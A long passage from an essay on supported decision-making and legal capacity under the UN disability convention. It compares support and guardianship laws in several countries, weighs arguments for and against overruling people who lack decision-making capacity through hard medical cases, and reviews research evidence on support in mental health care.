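- (d) the law recognises supporters whom people formally choose, the state helps isolated people find one, and third parties can check who a supporter is and challenge one who seems to be ignoring the person's wishes;
- (e) support costs the person little or nothing;
- (f) nobody uses a person's need for support as a reason to limit other rights, such as voting, marrying or consenting to treatment;
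- (g) the person can refuse support, and can change or end the relationship at any time;
- (h) safeguards cover every process involving legal capacity and support, so that others respect the person's will and preferences;
- (i) access to support does not depend on an assessment of mental capacity.

Conditions (d) and (g) give Daniel protections against Ruth. If she starts answering for him, the landlord can challenge her, and Daniel can dismiss her without giving a reason. Neither protection helps much if Daniel and Ruth are always alone together and he is afraid of losing her. Condition (g) also lets him turn down all help and sign a lease he has not understood, and condition (b) would bar anyone from stopping him for his own good.

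These conditions are expensive to meet. States may refuse other adjustments for disabled people if the burden is disproportionate, but the committee does not allow that excuse for support in exercising legal capacity, and it expects states to start work as soon as they ratify the Convention. It also warns them not to over-regulate people's lives. That warning is hard to reconcile with a full set of safeguards, because each register, form and inspection makes Ruth's help less like the help other tenants get from an aunt.

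### Countries that added support to existing law

British Columbia, Sweden and Texas all created new forms of support and kept the power to impose a substitute.

Under a British Columbia representation agreement, the representative must follow the adult's current wishes if it is reasonable to do so. If it is not, or if nobody can determine the current wishes, the representative follows wishes the adult expressed while capable. The word "reasonable" gives the representative a limited veto, which conflicts with condition (b). If Daniel lived in Vancouver and had appointed Ruth as his representative, she might be able to refuse to go along with a lease that would leave him without money for food.

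Sweden's personal ombudsmen work mainly with people who have serious mental illnesses. The service grew out of a psychiatric reform in the mid-1990s, after which many people lived outside hospital but got little help from the offices meant to serve them. An ombudsman acts only on the client's instructions and is independent of the health and social services. In Skåne, where former patients helped run the best-known service, ombudsmen may spend months getting to know someone who distrusts all officials before the person asks for anything. An ombudsman can go with a client to argue with a housing office but cannot sign for the client. A Swedish court can still appoint an administrator against a person's will, with power over the matters the court specifies.

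In the United States, Texas passed the first statute on supported decision-making agreements in 2015. An adult with a disability signs an agreement with a supporter, who may help them obtain information, understand their options and communicate a decision, but may not decide for them. A doctor or landlord who sees the agreement is supposed to rely on it, and is legally protected if they do so in good faith. Anyone who knows of the agreement and has reason to suspect abuse must report it. Seven more states and the District of Columbia had passed similar laws by the end of 2019. In Virginia, which passed its law later, officials set up a group to help write a standard agreement and a protocol against abuse. They also held 29 training sessions in the year to June 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Behavioral Health and Developmental Services' *Annual Report on Supported Decision-Making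 Agreements* (2025).

The Texas agreement is open only to people who need help but are not legally incapacitated. People with the most severe impairments can therefore still be placed under guardianship, contrary to condition (a). A 2017 model statute, adopted by Maine and Washington, links the two systems more closely by allowing a court to appoint a guardian only if clear and convincing evidence shows that the person cannot manage even with support. Support thus comes before guardianship, much as the English Act requires all practicable help before anyone can find a person incapable.

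### Countries that abolished guardianship for disabled adults

Peru went much further in 2018, when Legislative Decree 1384 recognised the full legal capacity of disabled adults and removed guardianship on grounds of disability from the Civil Code. A disabled adult may choose supporters before a notary or a judge, and decides what those supporters will do. They cannot act in the person's name unless the person gives them that power. If Daniel lived in Lima, a court could not stop him signing the lease on the ground that he had failed a test of understanding.

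When people cannot choose a supporter or communicate any wish, a Peruvian judge may appoint supporters for them after real and considerable efforts to find out what they want, and may authorise those supporters to represent them. The supporter must look for the best interpretation of the person's will, using their life history, earlier statements and what people close to them know. People in a coma who have not already chosen a supporter stay on the Civil Code's list of adults with restricted capacity. Peruvian law therefore covers the extreme cases that the disability organisations avoided addressing in 2006 by letting someone else decide, although it calls that person a supporter.

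Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 similarly presumes that every disabled adult has legal capacity and forbids new guardianship orders on grounds of disability. People can make support agreements, which last up to five years, or write advance directives. Someone else can ask a judge to assign support only if the disabled person cannot express their will by any means and their rights are at risk. The law also required judges to review all existing guardianship orders.

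Spain abolished guardianship for adults and the judicial declaration of incapacity in 2021, but kept an older institution called *curatela*. Under Law 8/2021, a *curador* normally assists the person, and a judge may let the *curador* represent them only in exceptional cases. The representative must then consider the person's history, beliefs and values and make the decision the person would have made, which is almost exactly the standard of substituted judgment. Spain has therefore abolished guardianship in name and removed its best-interests standard, but some Spaniards still have a court-appointed representative who decides for them.

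All three countries still allow one person to decide for another in some cases. Peru and Colombia made the larger change. A judge there may no longer appoint someone to decide for a disabled adult merely because that adult reasons badly, and must first establish that nobody can find out what the person wants. If a man with a moderate intellectual disability insists on an unwise lease, Peru's law would leave the decision to him, whereas many guardianship laws would give it to someone else.

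### Ireland's three levels of support

Until recently, an Irish court could make an adult "of unsound mind" a ward under an 1871 statute. The Government of Ireland announced that wardship was abolished when the 2015 Act took full effect in April 2023. The courts then had three years to review every ward's case.

The law firm Lavelle Partners describes three levels of support in the new system. A decision-making assistant helps someone who makes their own decisions, as Ruth does. A co-decision-maker decides jointly with the person, under an agreement registered with a new public body, the Decision Support Service. If the person cannot make a decision even with help, a court can appoint a decision-making representative to make it. An assessment of Daniel's abilities would therefore determine whether he signs his lease alone, signs it with Ruth, or leaves it to a representative. Condition (i)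 rules out using such an assessment to decide what support he gets.

The person's wishes count at every level. A co-decision-maker must go along with them unless this is likely to cause serious harm to the person or someone else. Section 41 of the Irish Act requires a representative to find out what the person wants, as far as possible, and help them communicate it. But the court can choose the representative, and the representative makes the decision, so the arrangement is still substitute decision-making by the committee's definition.

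Most people leaving wardship have received a representative, although this is supposed to be the last resort. Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* (2026) reports that the courts had discharged 326 wards by the end of January 2026. Of these, 260 (about four in five) got a representative and 31 got a co-decision-maker. The other 35 (about one in nine) were declared to have capacity and needed no court-ordered help. Many wards have severe impairments, and the first people discharged may differ from those still waiting.

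The National Disability Authority's *The journey from wardship to supported decision-making* (2026) draws on observations of 66 hearings, which led to 59 discharges. In five cases, the court appointed a representative for someone who could have decided with a co-decision-maker, because nobody suitable was willing or able to take the co-decision-maker role. Ireland keeps a panel of professional representatives but has no panel of co-decision-makers. These five people lost the final say because they had no suitable supporter, which is the problem states are meant to solve under condition (d).

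Wider figures show the same pattern. The Decision Support Service has registered over 7,000 arrangements, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report*. More than 5,000 are enduring powers of attorney, by which people choose in advance who will act for them, and over 2,000 are orders appointing representatives. The few others are agreements with assistants and co-decision-makers. Many people probably get informal help like Ruth's without any agreement, so the register is a better measure of how people use the new legal forms than of how much support they get.

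Wardship also did not end on time. By November 2025, courts had admitted another 166 wards on applications filed before the 2015 Act took effect. The Law Society of Ireland's *Looming wardship deadline can't be met without disruption* (2026) reports that about 1,400 people were still waiting in mid-March 2026. Parliament passed an amending Act on 31 March (Mondaq, 2026). The High Court can now extend the deadline in individual cases, but every ward must have a decision about their capacity by 25 October 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026).

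The first years have also shown how easily a court can overlook what someone wants. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* describes the case of Ava, a woman born in 1996 who has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. In 2026 the High Court discharged her from wardship and appointed a representative from the professional panel. Her half-sister appealed, arguing that Ava had wanted her father appointed and that the lawyer who spoke for Ava also acted for the official who had managed her affairs. In October the Supreme Court held that the High Court had misapplied the Act and ordered a new hearing. Ms Justice Hyland found no inherent defect in representation itself, though the UN committee would disagree.

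The International Disability Alliance's collection of the committee's findings, which runs to September 2025, has none on Ireland, but it shows how the committee treats countries with mixed systems. In 2025 the committee criticised Finland for the large number of people under guardianship and the narrow scope of its support service. The first criticism is surprising, since Latimier's figure for Finland was only 32 per 100,000. The committee and Latimier may be counting different things, because a Finnish court can appoint a guardian without restricting the person's legal capacity. The committee told Canada to lead its provinces in eliminating substitute decision-making and to repeal laws such as British Columbia's Mental Health Act, under which officials could treat a detained patient as having consented to psychiatric treatment. It objected to this law even though British Columbia had been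 early to introduce representation agreements. The committee also asked the European Union to stop encouraging its members to join a Hague treaty of 2000, because countries that join it recognise one another's guardianship orders.

### Can someone else do part of your thinking?

All these laws depend on being able to tell Daniel's decision from Ruth's. The philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argued that a decision can remain a person's own even if they need a great deal of help with it. A prosthetic leg does part of the work of walking, but the person wearing it is still the one walking. In the same way, they argued, a trusted helper can do some or even all of the reasoning for someone with a cognitive disability without replacing that person's idea of a good life with the helper's own.

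The comparison fits a well-known argument in the philosophy of mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that parts of a person's mind can lie outside the head. They imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. In their view, the information in the notebook is part of what he believes. Peterson, Karlawish and Largent applied the idea to supporters but saw a danger in it, because a supporter, unlike a notebook, has wishes that may influence the decision. Ruth, for example, may want Daniel to stay near his mother.

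Ruth could remember appointments, read the lease and do the sums, as a solicitor does for other tenants, and nobody would say that she had chosen the flat. She could also go through forty advertisements and show Daniel only the three flats that are near his work and have room for his bicycle. This gives her more influence, because he cannot choose a flat he never sees, but a letting agent has the same influence. She could also tell him which flat would suit him best. If he takes her advice because he trusts her, he does what many patients do when they accept a doctor's recommendation without following the reasons.

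So we can better judge whose decision it is by asking whether Daniel's wishes control the result. If he had disliked the flat, would Ruth have found out, and would the lease have stayed unsigned? The amount of thinking Ruth does cannot settle the question, and neither can her reasoning from Daniel's goals, because a Spanish representative has to do that too and still makes the decision. Daniel can control the result without understanding the repair clause, but he does need to grasp the main things he is agreeing to, such as that he will sleep there without his parents, and to know that he can say no without losing Ruth's help.

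Peterson and colleagues describe a harder case. Jane has moderate symptoms of dementia, and her doctor has offered her aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that requires monthly infusions and can cause swelling or small bleeds in the brain. Her husband John takes notes and calls the doctor twice to ask questions. The couple discuss the drug over coffee and on evening walks, and their daughter joins in. At the next appointment, the doctor asks Jane whether she wants the drug. She glances nervously at John, who nods and mouths "It's OK", and she replies that she and her family have decided together to decline.

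Paul Appelbaum and Manuel Trachsel had argued that the usual rules of informed consent need no change for supported decisions. Peterson and colleagues suggest that, on this view, Jane made the decision by herself. They think this account may satisfy the law but overlooks how the decision came about, over several days and among several people. Both descriptions could be true, since a family can work out a decision together that takes effect only if Jane agrees. The important question is whether John, by nodding, was reassuring Jane about a choice she had already made or giving her permission. The doctor could try to find out by talking to Jane alone and asking what worries her about the drug and what she thinks John would do if she said yes.

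This test stops working if someone cannot accept or reject anything in a way that others can recognise. Silvers and Francis wanted their account to include people with profound impairments. A helper would watch what pleases and upsets such a person, form an idea of a good life for them, and revise that idea as the person responds. With food, music or company, the person's reactions can correct the helper within minutes. With a lease, the person can react to the flat but not to the contract. Being visibly happier after a month there is a good reason for them to stay, but the person who signed the lease made the decision.

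## Whether anyone may ever be overruled for lack of capacity

The UN committee and its critics disagree most sharply about decisions such as refusing a life-saving operation, where more is at stake than the money Daniel may lose by renting a flat he cannot quite afford. The committee holds that nobody may overrule a disabled adult for choosing badly or for lacking the skills to choose. Most governments, and many psychiatrists and lawyers, think that overruling someone is occasionally necessary.

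### Three grounds for taking a decision away

Suppose Nora has schizophrenia and gangrene in one foot. Her surgeon thinks she will probably die unless he amputates the foot, but she refuses. In paragraph 15 of General Comment No. 1, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities lists three grounds on which states take such decisions away from people.

Under the status approach, Nora's diagnosis alone would be enough to find that she lacks capacity. Under the outcome approach, her refusal would be enough, because officials think no sensible person would choose to die of an infected foot. Under the functional approach, somebody examines how she reaches her decision.

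In England, the surgeon would apply the four-part test in the Mental Capacity Act. Nora understands the decision if she can explain in her own words what is wrong with her foot, what the operation involves and what will probably happen without it. She has to retain this information only long enough to decide, so forgetting it by the next morning does not count against her. She must also use or weigh it. If she can repeat the surgeon's warning but is certain that a voice has promised to heal her foot, the warning plays no part in her decision, and she would probably fail. She must also communicate her choice, by any means. If she says she would rather die with both feet than live in a nursing home, she passes, and the surgeon must not operate even if he thinks she is making a terrible mistake.

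Most US jurisdictions use a slightly different list, according to *Eating and drinking interventions for people at risk of lacking decision-making capacity*. Patients must understand the information, appreciate their own situation and its consequences, reason about risks and benefits, and communicate a choice. "Appreciate" covers the problem with Nora's voice more explicitly than the English wording does, because she knows what gangrene does to other people but does not believe it will happen to her.

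The older approaches can still influence a functional test. The English Act requires an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which is close to requiring a diagnosis. The surgeon is also more likely to question Nora's capacity if she refuses than if she agrees, so a choice he dislikes can still prompt an assessment. The committee rejects all three approaches.

### The argument for overruling

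Defenders of the functional test agree that neither a diagnosis nor an unwise choice justifies overruling anyone. Martin, Michalowski and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving CRPD Compliance*, argue that an inability to decide can. They wrote for the Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, and submitted their report to the UK Ministry of Justice. In outline, their argument runs:

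1. People should make their own decisions because this lets them direct their own lives.
2. A decision does this only if the person can understand and weigh what it involves, alone or with help.
3. Some people cannot do so for some decisions, even after others have given all the help they can.
4. Under the Convention, states must also protect disabled people's lives, health and safety.
5. If someone who cannot make a decision refuses what would keep them alive, honouring the refusal endangers their life without protecting their self-direction.
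6. So someone else may make that decision, provided the same rule applies to everybody.

Martin and colleagues imagine two severely ill patients who both protest against taking a medicine with unpleasant side effects. One understands that it could cure her and still does not want it. The other cannot understand this, however carefully anyone explains. Martin and colleagues think it would be unreasonable to treat the two alike, because only the first has decided to risk her life.

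The psychiatrist Tilman Steinert described a case from Germany in a debate in *World Psychiatry* (2019). A woman with a psychotic disorder refused an operation for breast cancer because she denied being ill. German law allowed doctors to treat such a patient by force only if they detained her in a psychiatric hospital. Since she was willing to stay there, they could not detain her, and she died. The Federal Constitutional Court later held that the state has a duty to protect patients like her, and required a change in the law.

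Some of the committee's defenders hold that a person with no ability to decide can still be autonomous if a supporter finds out what they want and makes it happen. Martin and colleagues reply that feeding a hungry mouse satisfies its preference but does not make it self-governing. They are right about autonomy, but autonomy may not be the only reason to respect a wish. The patient who cannot understand her medicine can still be terrified when nurses hold her down to give it to her.

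The committee's deeper objection to this argument is that legal capacity belongs to everyone simply because they are human, so nobody should have to earn it by showing skill. It also points out that states once denied legal capacity to women, particularly when they married, and to ethnic minorities. A defender of the functional test can answer that a wife's sex was no evidence of whether she understood a contract, whereas the test examines that understanding directly. The history is still a reason for caution, since lawmakers defended those rules as protection too.

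### Does the functional test discriminate?

In paragraph 15, the committee objects that states apply the functional test to disabled people in a discriminatory way. Martin and colleagues reply by distinguishing direct from indirect discrimination in employment law. An employer who advertises a men-only job discriminates directly. An employer who requires applicants to be at least six feet tall excludes more women than men, but this may be lawful if the job really requires tall people. The bar exam similarly keeps many people with learning disabilities out of the legal profession, but it would be absurd to read the Convention as banning it.

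They borrow a standard from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty. Under this standard, they accept a rule that falls more heavily on disabled people if it has a legitimate aim, uses objective criteria and is a reasonable means to that aim. They think the functional test qualifies because someone with no disability can fail it after a blow to the head, and many people with severe disabilities pass.

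Martin and colleagues do not defend the whole English test. If two people are equally unable to weigh a decision, the Act lets others overrule only the one whose difficulty comes from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. They conclude that this "diagnostic threshold" discriminates against disabled people, and they recommend deleting it.

The UN committee itself accepts some limits on legal capacity. Paragraph 32 of the General Comment lets a state restrict the legal capacity of people who are bankrupt or have a criminal conviction, as long as it does so on the same basis for everyone. A disabled man convicted of fraud can lose the right to make certain financial contracts, like anyone else convicted of fraud. Martin and colleagues argue that this shows the right is not absolute, and that a rule about anyone who cannot make a decision could be equally neutral. But the committee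 adds that a restriction must not have the "purpose or effect" of treating a person differently, and the functional test affects disabled people more than others.

Unequal effects alone are not enough to condemn a rule, since the bar exam has them too. But every would-be lawyer sits the bar exam, while hardly anyone without a disability has to prove that they understand a mortgage before signing it, and many would fail if they did. Martin and colleagues concede that disabled people are far more likely to be assessed. The committee's objection is therefore strongest against how officials choose whom to test, and deleting the diagnostic threshold would not change that. A legislature could test everyone who makes a sufficiently dangerous decision, but few people would welcome it.

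### Can an assessor see into someone's mind?

The committee also objects that people who use the functional test presume they can accurately assess "the inner-workings of the human mind", and then deny a core human right to anyone who fails. In its view, mental capacity depends on social and political circumstances, as do the professions that assess it, so capacity is not an objective, natural fact.

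Martin and colleagues accept that capacity depends on such circumstances but deny that this makes it subjective. Unemployment and the methods economists use to measure it also depend on politics, yet the difference between high and low unemployment is objective. A patient whose memory lasts less than a minute differs measurably from one with early Alzheimer's disease who can still discuss a treatment with his doctor. In borderline cases, the English Act presumes capacity, so the person should keep the decision.

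The psychiatrist George Szmukler adds in World Psychiatry that independent assessors using the standard criteria agree with each other very closely. Flynn (2019), in *The rejection of capacity assessments*, disputes that such assessments are objective. She cites psychological research in which people came up with reasons for their decisions only when asked, and the reasons rarely matched how they had decided. When the surgeon asks Nora to explain her refusal, he may therefore be measuring how well she can make a convincing case.

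Agreement between assessors does not answer Flynn's objection, because two doctors with the same training may share prejudices. Her evidence matters most for the "weighing" part of the test, where an articulate person has an unfair advantage, and much less when someone cannot take in the basic facts, because the assessor is then not judging the quality of that person's reasons.

The legal scholar John Dawson points out that the law relies throughout on mental concepts such as intention and foresight. He also compares the functional test to the rule against blind people driving, which nobody regards as a denial of their human rights. Michelle Funk and Natalie Drew, who work at the World Health Organization, reply that blindness is an objective fact and impaired decision-making is not. They add that a blind person mainly wants to get from one place to another, and that states must make this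 possible, just as they should help people decide. But a blind person often gets somewhere because somebody else drives, which makes the comparison awkward for opponents of substitute decision-making, though they can reply that the passenger still chooses the destination.

### Abolition or last resort

Paragraph 28 of the General Comment forbids states to keep substitute decision-making alongside supported decision-making, so a country would be in breach even if it appointed only one guardian in ten years, after every kind of support had failed.

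The committee's supporters fear that any exception will spread. Funk and Drew write that many recent mental health laws contain strict rules on the "exceptional" use of force, and that these rules have not worked. Dainius Pūras, then the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health, and Piers Gooding, a researcher in Melbourne, argue that exceptions "filter into the norm". They think doctors develop better alternatives when the law no longer allows force, and cite Germany, where this seems to have happened after courts restricted involuntary treatment. Ireland's heavy use of representatives for people leaving wardship gives the supporters' fear some support.

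Governments have mostly refused to go this far. Some states entered reservations or declarations when they ratified, and others objected when the committee circulated a draft of the comment. *A legal capacity revolution is possible* (Lewis 2014) quotes Denmark's warning that without substitute decisions some people would risk exploitation, neglect or being "left to die". Germany observed that not even a substantial minority of states shared the committee's interpretation, and doubted that an understanding shared by the parties to a treaty could be a "misunderstanding" of it. Germany's point is a strong argument about what the states agreed to, but it does not show that they were right, since the Convention was meant to change what states were doing.

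Other human rights bodies are divided. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights and the Working Group on Arbitrary Detention support an absolute ban on involuntary detention and treatment. The UN Human Rights Committee allows detention as a last resort, if it is necessary and proportionate to protect the person from serious harm or to prevent injury to others. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights upheld a Finnish decision not to let a man with an intellectual disability live where he wanted, because he could not adequately understand what the move would mean.

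A group of clinicians criticised the comment in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues, 2015). As Szmukler summarises their argument, an absolute ban on involuntary treatment would threaten disabled people's own rights to life, health and access to justice. They also feared for families and the public, and expected more stigma against mental illness. They complained that the committee had little expertise in mental illness and had consulted too narrowly, and said that many people who use mental health services accept involuntary treatment as a last resort. According to Szmukler, surveys in Scotland, South Africa and England support this last point. But the committee also has support from patients who describe forced treatment as a source of deep pain and trauma.

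The World Psychiatric Association has asked the committee to reconsider, and wants any later amendment of the Convention to recognise the protection of people who cannot protect themselves. The American psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum also favours an amendment, which would need the votes of two-thirds of the states. He thinks that until then governments should ignore the Convention where it interferes with common-sense protection. This is risky, because a government that ignores one article when it seems unreasonable can do the same with the others.

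The Essex Autonomy Project tried to find a position between abolishing substitute decision-making and keeping the existing law. Martin and colleagues would keep the functional test of capacity but drop its diagnostic threshold. They would also keep best-interests decisions for people who lack capacity, but with a strong presumption that the decision-maker should follow the person's wishes if others can reasonably find them out. Anyone who wanted to overrule the person would have to show a good enough reason. Donnelly also wants English law to give the person's wishes more weight without abolishing substitutes.

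*Mental Capacity, Dignity and Human Rights* gives a different defence of last-resort substitutes, treating all human rights as equally important and interdependent. In one of its examples, Jess, who is 76 and has advanced dementia, lives with the son she has always favoured. He keeps her locked in a laundry under the house, where the police find her malnourished and soiled. She does not object. A supporter who followed only what she expressed might leave her there. The committee would answer that the Convention also protects her from abuse and that she can hardly have chosen this freely.

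### Settled will and present preference

Szmukler seeks a solution in the phrase "will and preferences", which the Convention never defines. He defines a preference as liking one option more than another at the moment, and a person's will as their deeply held, reasonably stable and coherent beliefs, values and commitments. The two usually agree. When they conflict over a serious decision, he would generally follow the person's will.

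Szmukler starts from advance directives. Suppose a woman writes, while she is well, that she expects to refuse treatment during her next psychotic episode and wants her doctors to treat her anyway. If they follow the directive when she refuses, they act on values she has held for years, whereas obeying her refusal would make the directive pointless. Szmukler thinks the doctors should also give those values heavy weight if she never wrote a directive but her friends and past choices show that she held them.

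This further step is open to doubt. If Buchanan and Brock were right that a directive is an act and not just evidence, her friends can report what she valued but cannot provide consent she never gave.

Szmukler uses the distinction to redefine capacity and best interests. On his definitions, a person's capacity is impaired when their will and their present preference seriously diverge, and acting in their best interests means giving effect to their will. He and Dawson had earlier proposed a "fusion law" that would apply these principles to everyone, whether their capacity was impaired by psychosis, a head injury or a reaction to a drug. It would replace separate mental health laws, many of which allow doctors to treat psychiatric patients by force even when the patients can make the decision themselves.

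Szmukler admits that people's values can really change. The change is usually gradual and understandable, but some people have sudden religious conversions. Someone with a long-standing psychosis may also develop a new outlook that is stable enough to count as their own. He would decide dementia cases case by case.

Bartlett (2019), in *Will and preferences in the overall CRPD project*, thinks Szmukler is closer to the committee than he seems. Szmukler apparently gives a person's wishes weight in proportion to how clear and reliable they are, whereas current law draws a sharp line between capacity and incapacity. In hard cases he would also act on the best available account of what the person wants. Bartlett is more worried about who gives that account. Psychiatrists have for generations been central to a system in which the state manages people with mental disabilities, and Bartlett is not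 sure the profession is ready to give up control. He also points out that decisions matter only if there are options, and a patient who refuses the hospital may have nowhere decent to live.

Flynn disagrees with Szmukler more fundamentally. She argues that when an outsider sees a conflict between a person's will and preferences, the person may have learned from experience or changed their mind. She would try every possible way of communicating with the person and talk to the supporters they trust. If the person's wishes are still unclear and the decision cannot wait, she would have someone act on the best interpretation of those wishes. But she would not let anyone use a functional test, or a theory about the person's deeper will, to override a clearly expressed preference.

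Steinert describes a severely depressed man who is convinced that he is the devil and that only his death can save the world. To justify overruling him, Szmukler could point to everything the man valued before he fell ill and to the good chance that treatment will remove the delusion. Flynn does not discuss such a case, but her rule seems to give his doctors no power to stop him if persuasion and support fail. Silvana Galderisi, an Italian psychiatrist, writes that people who wanted to die when deeply depressed are often very grateful afterwards to the doctors who treated them, even by force. But doctors may hear less from patients who were harmed and stayed away. Even so, Szmukler has the better answer, because the man's choice rests on a false belief that he would probably abandon within months.

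### Four hard cases

**An unconscious patient.** A woman arrives at hospital unconscious after a car crash, with no papers, and needs surgery within the hour. The committee's critics would say she lacks capacity and operate in her best interests. Abolitionists would also operate, but they would presume that she wants to live, as most people do, and call this the best interpretation of her will. *A Key, Not a Straitjacket* (2020), which argues for an eventual ban on all psychiatric coercion, includes life-saving treatment of an unconscious person among the rare cases in which medicine may proceed without consent.

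The committee's wording needlessly complicates this question. Under paragraph 41, states may not let substitutes consent to medical treatment for disabled people, and in paragraph 42 the committee recommends that decisions about a person's body be made only with that person's own free and informed consent. Taken literally, this would prevent surgeons from operating on a disabled woman who could not consent, even if they could operate on a non-disabled patient in the same condition, which the committee almost certainly did not intend.

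Suppose a woman who has had severe anorexia for years refuses food, and her doctors think she will soon die. An abolitionist would keep offering her different therapists, a different ward, and help from people who have recovered, but would not let anyone feed her by force. Steinert argues that if she still refused, she would die, in violation of her right to life.

The critics would feed her if she failed the functional test, but she might pass. People with anorexia can often explain their condition and its danger clearly, so doctors who want to overrule them tend to argue that the illness has distorted their values. Philosophers have compared such patients with Jehovah's Witnesses, because doctors respect a Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion even when the patient will die without it. Szmukler's distinction is of limited help, because eating as little as possible may have been the woman's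 highest value for years. Steinert, who favours treatment, admits that calling this a mere preference requires relying on the idea of mental illness or assuming that she really wants what most people want. Her values before she fell ill could be a guide, but if she fell ill at fourteen, she may not have formed adult values by then. The critics are then close to judging her incapable because of what she chose, which is the outcome approach they reject.

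A woman with bipolar disorder spent all her savings during her last manic episode. While well, she signed a directive asking for hospital treatment, even if she objects, if she stops sleeping and begins spending wildly and her sister agrees that she is in crisis. This is a Ulysses clause, named after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. She is now manic and refuses to go to the hospital.

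Flynn would let people write such clauses and choose what brings them into force, although she expects few to want one. Funk and Drew would also allow them but would consult the woman's supporters before overruling her. The critics would admit her too, on the ground that she lacks capacity. If she had never signed anything, Szmukler could rely on her known values and treat her, but Flynn would have to respect her refusal.

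Even the signed directive is awkward for abolitionists. If the woman has full legal capacity at every moment, they have to explain why last year's signature should override her when she says today that she revokes it. Flynn can answer that she chose the conditions herself. But other patients can normally withdraw their consent to treatment whenever they like, so holding her to those conditions gives her less control over her body than they have. The critics can explain more simply why the directive should stand, because they can say she was able to weigh the decision when she signed the directive and cannot now.

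Lewis imagines Adam, who has a profound intellectual disability and does not speak. His mother notices a change in his behaviour and takes him to a dentist, who finds a cavity. Adam cries and pushes the dentist away. He may object to having the tooth filled, or only to being frightened. Nobody can ask him whether he would accept an hour of fear to end months of pain.

The critics would probably sedate Adam and fill the tooth in his best interests. Abolitionists would first look for a less frightening way to treat him, perhaps over several short visits with his mother beside him, and a good critic would do the same. If that failed, abolitionists could interpret his will as a wish to be free of pain and fill the tooth, or treat his pushing as a refusal and leave it. Szmukler mentions an Australian proposal to use human rights to guide the decision when nobody can tell what a person wants. Adam's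 right to health favours the filling, so this approach would probably lead to the same treatment as the best-interests standard.

### Is best interpretation substitution renamed?

In Adam's case, his mother or the dentist decides, whatever anyone calls the decision. Germany's complaint seemed fair to Lewis, although he campaigned against guardianship as head of a disability rights organisation. He asked whether activists who call every such decision "support" are acting like governments that call a thirty-bed institution a "living centre".

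Opgenhaffen (2022), in *The Universal Right to Legal Capacity*, thinks much of the disagreement comes from using the word "substitute" in two senses. On his reading, the committee objects only to decisions that go against the person's will. If a patient is in a vegetative state and a doctor keeps them alive because they would have wanted it, the doctor is supporting the patient in the committee's sense and substituting for them in the ordinary sense.

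Opgenhaffen's reading fits the committee's purpose better than it fits the committee's current text. He relied on the 2014 definition of substitute decision-making, which was corrected in 2018. Under the corrected definition, an arrangement can count as substitute decision-making even if it follows the person's wishes. If a judge appoints Adam's mother to interpret his will, and could do so over his protest, she seems to be a substitute decision-maker under that definition.

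Best interpretation sometimes leads to different decisions from best interests, which makes the name matter less. Suppose a man with advanced dementia can no longer say where he wants to live, but told everyone for years that he would rather risk a fatal fall at home than move into care. Someone deciding by best interpretation should try to keep him at home, while someone deciding by best interests, understood as an objective standard, could move him because he would be safer. The difference shrinks if the law already gives his known wishes priority, as Martin and colleagues propose, and almost disappears for a person like Adam, because there is so little to interpret. So the charge is right about who decides, but wrong if it means the change of standard makes no difference.

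Calling the decision Adam's own also affects who is responsible for it. The philosopher Matthé Scholten and the psychiatrist Jakov Gather warned that the committee's approach would make the disabled person alone formally responsible and make a supporter's undue influence harder to detect. A guardian who authorises the filling at least does so openly, and a court can review it. Flynn endorses a partial remedy, which requires supporters to be able to give a reasonable account of how they reached their interpretation. For this to protect Adam, his mother would have to explain why she thinks he would want the tooth filled, and someone else would need the power to disagree with her.

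## What is known about support in practice and about supporters who take over

The committee and its critics disagree about principle and also make different predictions. Abolitionists expect people to do better when others help them decide, while critics expect some to come to harm. Researchers have tested the first prediction mostly in mental health care, where they can count hospital admissions and compare symptom scores. They know far less about how often supporters exploit or dominate the people they help.

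### Shared decisions and supported decisions

Much of the evidence concerns shared decision-making, in which a clinician and a patient decide together. The clinician knows the drugs' side effects, and the patient knows which of them would make her job impossible. A supporter, by contrast, leaves the final say to the patient, and may be a friend with no medical training. This difference matters most when people disagree. If Nora and her psychiatrist cannot agree on a drug, they have no shared decision, and the law may still let him treat her by force. The kind of supporter the UN committee has in mind would help Nora refuse.

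*Shared decision-making interventions for people with mental health conditions*, a 2022 Cochrane review, covers 15 randomised trials with 3,141 adults, most of whom had severe conditions such as schizophrenia, depression or bipolar disorder. The evidence was too weak to show whether sharing decisions improved symptoms or kept people out of hospital. Patients who received the interventions may feel more involved straight after an appointment. In three trials with 534 participants, they rated their involvement 0.63 standard deviations higher than patients who did not, which is a moderate difference. There was too little evidence to say whether the feeling lasted. Appointments probably took no longer, although people often object that sharing decisions takes too much time.

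Feeling involved in a decision is also weak evidence of who made it. For example, a tactful doctor can leave a patient feeling consulted about a prescription the doctor had already written.

### What support changes in mental health care

*Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) is a broader review. It covers 140 articles published between 2008 and October 2023, including interview studies, before-and-after studies and trials. It includes any arrangement in which a particular person or a digital tool helped patients take a larger part in planning their treatment, so it mixes shared with supported decision-making.

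Nine of the studies measured quality of life. Of the seven with a control group, one favoured support and six found no significant difference. One of the two uncontrolled studies found an improvement. Results were better for some other outcomes, as these counts of controlled studies from the review show. Some comparison groups received another kind of help, such as planning without a facilitator, instead of usual care.

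| Outcome | Studies favouring support | Studies finding no significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 1 | 6 |
| Depression | 0 | 6 |
| Hospital admissions | 2 | 9 |
| Length of hospital stay | 2 | 7 |
| Involuntary admissions | 3 | 2 |
| Scores on recovery scales | 3 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 2 | 1 |

Counting studies is crude because a large trial counts no more than a small one. Francis and colleagues could not pool the results because researchers had tested different kinds of help and measured them in different ways. Several trials were also too small to detect a modest benefit, or their clinicians did not deliver the support as planned. Still, the pattern is plausible. Help with planning seems to have little effect on how depressed people are or how often they go into hospital, but it may make involuntary admission less likely.

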